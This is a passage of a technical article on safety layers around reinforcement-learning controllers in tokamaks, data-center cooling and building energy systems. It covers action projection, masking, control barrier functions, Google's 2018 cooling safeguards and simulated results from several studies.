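Both kinds of limit are soft penalties in the usual sense, but their weights differ greatly. If a violation counts as 1, one step beyond a hard limit is penalized as much as 10,000 steps of elapsed time. The penalty applies only when the probability of breaking a limit exceeds 5 percent, because avoiding every conceivable violation would make the ramp-down too slow.

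An early plan met the limit on vertical instability in simulation but failed on TCV. A small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall increased the instability's growth rate tenfold, and the plasma moved vertically out of control. The team then added gap errors to the training. A later shot had similar errors, but the growth rate did not jump.

The original ramp-down had disrupted at about 80 kiloamperes and 4 kilojoules. On the last day of experiments, all four shots got below the goal of 40 kiloamperes, including two that started from a current 20 percent higher than before. One of those two also survived a beam failure and a tearing mode that the model didn't include. The improvement in final energy was statistically significant, but the improvement in final current was significant only if two shots spent fixing old software were excluded. Wang and colleagues urge caution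 because the experiment had only nine shots. They also suspect that a human expert with the same fast model might find similar plans, since the learned ones were fairly simple.

### The price of a disruption on a larger machine

On a small research tokamak, a disruption usually just cuts short a shot lasting a few seconds. ITER's planned current of 15 million amperes is about 107 times that of the standard TCV plasma in the ramp-down tests. Magnetic energy grows with the square of the current, so ITER's would be more than 11,000 times TCV's, even before accounting for ITER's size. An ITER ramp-down counts as harmless once the current falls to 3 million amperes, which is still 21 times TCV's starting current. In a power plant, a disruption could also stop electricity production during repairs, which robots would have to do because the inside of the machine becomes radioactive.

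The disruption risk that a gain in performance can justify depends on how much output a disruption loses. Suppose a 5 percent higher $\beta_N$ raises fusion output by 10 percent. If a disruption loses half a pulse of output, the gain is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 20 percentage points to the chance of disruption per pulse. If repairs take the time of 1,000 pulses, the limit falls to 0.01 percentage points. Such a small risk is hard to confirm by testing. An operator would need about 30,000 pulses without a disruption to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, over three times as many pulses as the tearing network's data set contains.

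Degrave and colleagues give no guarantee against disruptions, so they call for a separate protection layer on machines that can't tolerate them. PACMAN, the DIII-D software that ran the follow-up, has some protection of this kind. Its last stage holds heating power, gas flow and coil currents within fixed limits. If an essential sensor fails or two controllers send conflicting commands, it sends no command. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest making a safe ramp-down the default in future. They also consider the software too slow for vertical instabilities that develop in less than a millisecond.

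## Overrides, action projection and shields around the controller

Like DIII-D's engineers, designers of building and energy systems put separate protection around learned controllers. The five main methods differ in the knowledge of the plant they require and in what they can guarantee.

| Device | What it needs to know | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed range for each command | The two ends of the range | Each command stays in its range |
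| Masking, which removes forbidden commands before the controller chooses | The rules and the current state of the equipment | The controller never picks a command the rules forbid |
| Action projection, which replaces a forbidden command by the nearest permitted one | Formulas for the limits and the current value of everything in them | The command satisfies the formulas, if any command can |
| Predictive shield, which blocks or changes commands that would break a limit later | A model of the plant and accurate sensor readings | Later readings stay within the limits, if the model's errors stay within a known margin |
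| Fallback and interlocks | A trigger, preferably from a separate sensor | Control passes to simpler rules, or a machine stops, whatever the learned controller does |

An interlock is an independent rule, often built into a machine, that stops the machine when conditions are dangerous. For example, an interlock can shut down a chiller when its water stops flowing.

Narrowed ranges are easy to check but crude. Suppose a room has two fans whose speeds, as fractions of the maximum, must sum to at least 1.0. A minimum of 0.3 for each fan would allow both to run at 0.3, which supplies too little air. A minimum of 0.5 for each would prevent that but also rule out running them at 0.4 and 0.6, which supplies enough.

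Masking suits choices from a list, such as how many chillers to run. If a learner gives three options probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent and a rule forbids the most likely one, software sets that probability to zero and rescales the others to 60 and 40 percent. The software needs correct records to apply such rules. If it restarts and loses the time of a chiller's last start, it can no longer enforce a two-hour rule that depends on that time.

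### The nearest permitted command

Projection can handle a limit on several commands at once. If $a$ is the proposed command and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of permitted ones, the software sends

$$\Pi_{\mathcal{A}}(a) = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} \|a' - a\|^2.$$

Suppose the controller proposes fan speeds of 0.3 and 0.5, which sum to 0.8, and the software has to add 0.2 in total. To keep the sum of the squared changes as small as possible, it adds 0.1 to each speed. This gives the nearest permitted pair, 0.4 and 0.6, at a distance of $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$. Speeding up only one fan would give a distance of 0.2.

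The nearest command does not always use the least power. If fan power rises with the cube of speed, two fans running at speeds of 0.4 and 0.6 use 12 percent more power than two running at 0.5, though both pairs move the same amount of air.

The projection also has to account for all the limits at once. Suppose a noise rule caps the second fan at 0.55. Projecting onto the airflow limit and then applying the cap gives 0.4 and 0.55, which is again too little air. Projecting onto both limits together gives 0.45 and 0.55. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) warns that some safety layers assume only one constraint matters at a time, and that their linear formulas can misrepresent a strongly nonlinear plant.

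If another rule capped the first fan at 0.4, no pair of fan settings would satisfy all three rules. Projection would then have no valid command to return, and the plant would need a fallback, as the commercial chiller plants did when the filters removed every candidate command.

### Shields that look ahead

A simple predictive shield simulates the proposed command for one step and rejects it if the model predicts a violation. This can let the plant get so close to a limit that no later command can keep it on the safe side. A control barrier function is meant to prevent that. It is a function $h(x)$ of the plant's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the condition for controllers that act in steps as a limit on how quickly the safety margin may shrink. A common form is

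$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1.$$

For a server hall with a limit of 27°C, the margin is $h = 27 - T$. With $\kappa = 0.25$, it may shrink by at most a quarter in each step. At 25°C the margin is 2 K and may shrink to 1.5 K, so the next temperature may be at most 25.5°C. At 26.6°C the hall may warm by at most 0.1 K in the next step.

The shield needs a model to turn this into a limit on commands. Suppose the hall warms by 2 K per step without cooling, and full cooling removes 3 K. With cooling at a fraction $u$ of its maximum, the next temperature is $T + 2 - 3u$. At 25°C the condition requires $u \ge 0.5$. If the learner proposes 0.3, the shield sends 0.5, the nearest value the condition permits. A shield that checked only the next temperature would have accepted $u = 0$, because the hall would reach exactly 27°C.

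If the servers' load doubles and adds 4 K per step to the hall's temperature, the hall still warms by 1 K per step under full cooling. No command satisfies the condition at 25°C, and the hall will soon exceed its limit, so $27 - T$ isn't a valid barrier function for that load. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that finding a function that remains valid when commands are bounded is harder than using one.

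### Google's autonomous cooling system of 2018

The best-known combination of these devices ran in several of Google's data centers. Operators there found that carrying out the earlier system's recommendations by hand took too much effort, and asked whether it could act by itself. As Gamble and Gao describe the 2018 version, cloud software took a snapshot of thousands of sensors every five minutes. It discarded possible commands it had low confidence in, checked the best remaining ones against the operators' list of safety constraints, and sent them to the data center. The local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators could switch from AI control back to the site's ordinary rules at any time.

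The announcement lists eight safeguards:

| Safeguard | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Make sure the system doesn't violate safety constraints |
| Automatic failover | Move to a neutral state if it does |
| Smooth transfer | Prevent sudden changes during a failover |
| Two-layer verification | Check commands before carrying them out |
| Constant communication | Keep the cloud software and the plant in contact |
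| Uncertainty estimation | Carry out only high-confidence commands |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant after an exit from AI control |
| Human override | Let operators overrule any command |

Verification and uncertainty estimation happen before a command reaches the plant. Automatic failover begins after a violation, so it can shorten the violation but not prevent it.

The two checks protect better against a software error or a garbled message than against a faulty sensor that both rely on. Suppose each check misses 1 percent of forbidden commands. If the misses are independent, both checks miss one forbidden command in 10,000. If half of each check's misses come from a shared faulty sensor, both miss about one in 200. The announcement doesn't describe how far the two checks share sensors.

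Google also kept the controller within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller energy savings, and planned to widen the range later. The reported improvement still grew from 12 to around 30 percent in nine months, while the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao credit the additional data. But the figure is a twelve-month average, which can rise just because older months drop out. If the average at launch covered a year at 12 percent, and the improvement then jumped to 36 percent and stayed there, the average nine months later would be 30 percent without any further learning.

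The announcement does not report how many failovers, operator exits or rejected commands occurred. It shows that Google took the risk seriously, but not how often the safeguards were needed or whether each one worked.

Later information is sparse and partly contradictory. In January 2026, Data Centre Magazine (2026) wrote that Google's system recommends actions that people review and implement, and that more automation is planned. This contradicts the 2018 announcement, which is closer to the source. The magazine may have been describing the 2016 system, or Google may have returned some sites to manual approval. The published highlights of Google's *2026 environmental report* (2026) mention more efficient hardware and software but not the cooling controller. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics questioned whether anyone could reproduce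 the 40 percent saving of 2016. It describes the 17.9 percent cost reduction from MPC on Google's server floors as better documented.

### Experiments with safety layers

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a 2026 survey, concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. Most comparisons of a learner with and without a safety layer therefore come from simulations, such as the one in which Wang and colleagues corrected commands that would have overheated a server hall.

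In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026), Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues simulated one bedroom in a Swiss research building. A grid operator could ask the controller to use, for example, 30 percent less energy than usual for several hours. The reward penalized missed requests, but the learner still missed some. The researchers then added a filter that divides the remaining energy budget by the remaining time and allows a tolerance above that average. If 1.2 kWh is left for six hours, the average is 0.2 kW, and a 20 percent tolerance raises the limit to 0.24 kW. The tolerance shrinks toward the end of the period.

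| Controller, one simulated month | Discomfort (K h) | Energy (kWh) | Cost (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 97.1 | 134.6 | 40.75 |
| Learner without grid requests | 75.6 | 68.0 | 21.41 |
| Learner with grid requests | 100.6 | 63.7 | 18.07 |
| Learner with grid requests and filter | 103.6 | 69.0 | 19.42 |

Jüni and colleagues report that the filter met every request, though they don't count how many the learner missed without it. The filter increased energy use by 8 percent, cost by 7 percent and discomfort by 3 percent. Most of the extra discomfort came from the requests. Discomfort was 45.5 percent lower than under the rules in a three-day test, but 7 percent higher than under the rules when the filtered learner ran for the month.

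*District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve* (Yu, Hui and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger simulation, of a plant in Hengqin, China, that cools 12 buildings. To support the grid, the plant had to stay below 60 MW for 15 minutes, when its normal daily peak was 96 MW. The paper treats these figures as electric power, but they are probably cooling output, because 96 MW of electricity would produce over three times as much cooling as the plant can deliver.

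One learner was penalized for failing to meet the 60 MW power cap, and it sometimes exceeded the cap by 40 MW or more during training. Another had a safety layer that reduced the flow of chilled water whenever the predicted power was too high, and it stayed under the cap throughout training. Once trained, both learners met the cap. With the safety layer, the worst building strayed 0.93 K from its temperature target, compared with 1.18 K under the penalty, but the average deviation was slightly higher, at 0.85 K rather than 0.80 K. Yu and colleagues don't report total energy use. They found that no controller could meet a cap below 45 MW, because each building has a minimum water flow.

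In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) built four copies of a house's electrical system in Brussels, with real batteries and solar panels and artificial loads for the household and its electric car. Simple rules, MPC, a decision tree and a reinforcement learner took turns controlling the houses over a 48-day schedule. Each controller chose new setpoints every 15 minutes, and a projection layer corrected them every five seconds to keep the grid connection within its limit.

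The learner still exceeded the limit by a total of 593.9 Wh, equivalent to being 1 kW over for 36 minutes. The decision tree exceeded it by 27.1 Wh. Electricity cost 25.5 percent more with the learner, which was still training, than with the other controllers. All four controllers used the layer, so the experiment can't show how much it reduced the violations. Ruddick and colleagues call the layer error-prone but found it useful for every controller, including the simple rules.

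A shield can also be a poor substitute for a competent controller. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, simulated a small power grid in runs of up to 200 steps, with a shield that rejected any command that would overload a line in the next step.

| Controller | Average steps before the run ended | Average peak line loading |
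|---|---|---|
| Learner | 164 | 92% of the limit |
| Learner with shield | 188 | 89% |
| Random commands with shield | 102 | 96% |

The shield helped the learner, but random commands behind the same shield did worse than the learner alone. Malik describes safety as an invariant that holds regardless of the policy. The short runs with random commands show that looking one step ahead doesn't achieve that.

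### Missing limits and wrong models

A shield enforces only the limits on its list. The filter in the Swiss bedroom enforced the grid operator's energy budget but had no minimum room temperature. Engineers can usually add a limit to a shield without retraining the learner, whereas changing the reward requires new training and has effects that are harder to predict. A facility manager can also read the list. But somebody has to notice that a limit is missing, and people may be less likely to check for gaps when the shield reports perfect compliance.

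A shield's formulas can be wrong too. The formula that Ruddick and colleagues print for their projection adds the battery's correction to the car charger's before squaring the sum, so an increase in one cancels a decrease in the other. Applied to the two fans, it would give 0.9 and 0.1 the same score as 0.4 and 0.6. The software may use the ordinary distance, but an engineer who copied the printed formula would get a projection that can make large, unnecessary changes.

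Predictive shields also suffer from model error. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested barrier filters on simulated robots. For a flying robot, the lowest barrier value in each run averaged about 0.24 to 0.36, which is safe. For a walker and a runner, it averaged about −7.8 and −18.8 and never improved. The filter ran throughout, but its margin for model error was so large that its constraints were trivial to satisfy, so it never enforced these two robots' speed limit.

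Engineers can catch this by comparing the shield's predictions with the readings that follow. If the errors exceed the margin the design assumed, the plant should switch to its fallback. An interlock with its own sensor also helps, because it doesn't depend on the model.

### Learners that rely on the correction

Projection can prevent a learner from being penalized for bad commands. In the fan example, projection maps the proposals (0.3, 0.5), (0.0, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) to the same command, so all three earn the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favor the permitted pair, and if someone later switches projection off, the fans may run at 0.0 and 0.2.

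*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) tested what happens after such a change. The learner ran a microgrid, a small power network that can separate from the main grid and must keep enough charge in its batteries to do so. With the full safety layer, the largest shortfall in charge was practically zero. When the part that prepares for separation was removed, the largest shortfall was 0.40. For a learner trained without any layer, it was 0.67. The first learner depended on the layer, but training with it still produced more caution than training without it.

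Designers can discourage this reliance by penalizing corrections. Ruddick and colleagues subtracted €1 from the reward whenever a proposed action would have broken a limit. At the 9.2 kW limit, a house can draw 2.3 kWh in a 15-minute step, so the penalty exceeds the cost of that electricity unless the price is above €0.43 per kWh. Operators can also use the number of corrections as a warning sign, since a sudden increase may mean that the plant has changed or a sensor has failed.

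### What protection costs

A safety layer can reduce savings, as it did in the Swiss bedroom, but the learner without one had saved some of its energy by missing grid requests. It is fairer to compare savings under a safety layer with those of the best controller that meets the limits. A shield that blocks only commands that would lead to a violation leaves all of that controller's commands available, and a learner that trains with the shield can find them. The avoidable losses come from safety margins that are wider than necessary.

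Stricter limits can increase energy use in real buildings. In summer tests in Lausanne, the controller in *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2024) used 24.3 percent less energy than the existing controller with a loose comfort limit and 20.5 percent less with a tighter one. The tighter limit thus used 5 percent more energy than the loose one, but reduced comfort violations by 39.8 percent. This was a predictive controller with an adjustable limit, not a shield around a learner, but the trade-off is similar.

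Designers can also try to prove a policy safe before installing it, so that it needs no corrections. Ziadi and colleagues tried this for a learner in their simulated Moroccan houses. From recorded data, they estimated that the next room temperature could differ by up to 0.997 K between a recorded state and a similar unrecorded one. Their theorem guarantees that temperatures will stay between 20 and 26°C if every recorded temperature is at least that far inside the band, between about 21 and 25°C. But the paper reports only that the temperatures stayed between 20 and 26°C, which doesn't meet the condition. The proof also depends on constants estimated from the same data.

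The certified policy's reward put 99 percent of its weight on comfort. The 27.6 percent energy saving came from a different learner, for which the paper reports no certificate.

### Keeping the fallback ready

A fallback that runs only in emergencies can fail long before anyone finds out. Suppose it develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average. If engineers test it every year and repair any fault they find, it is out of order about 5 percent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.4 percent. If nobody tests it for five years, there is a 39 percent chance that it has failed by the end of that period.

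The old rules can also become outdated without breaking. If a company replaces a chiller and updates only the learned controller, the old rules still contain setpoints for the previous chiller. Operators may also forget how to run the plant by hand. The chiller trials avoided much of this because the old rules ran every other day, but in a permanent installation they won't run regularly unless someone schedules it.

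Simple rules can also be unsafe. In the Brussels houses, the fallback was the battery's ordinary mode, with the car charging at full power. That could have tripped the main circuit breaker, so Ruddick and colleagues passed the fallback's commands through the safety layer as well.

The switch also has to happen early enough for the fallback to act before the limit is reached. Suppose a server hall has a limit of 27°C, the air is warming by 0.2 K a minute, and the fallback takes five minutes to start another chiller. A switch at 26.5°C would let the hall reach 27.5°C, so the trigger has to be at 26°C or below. On a tokamak, there may be no time to switch.

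*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centers, recommends first running a new controller in "shadow mode", where it reads live sensors and calculates commands while the existing system keeps control and software logs the differences. The new controller then gets supervised control of a small, non-critical part of the plant. Shadow mode can reveal how often a shield would intervene, but it can't test the handover back to the existing system, because that system never stops running. To test the handover, operators have to switch off the learned controller on purpose, first on a mild day, when a failure would do little harm, and later when the plant is under heavy load.
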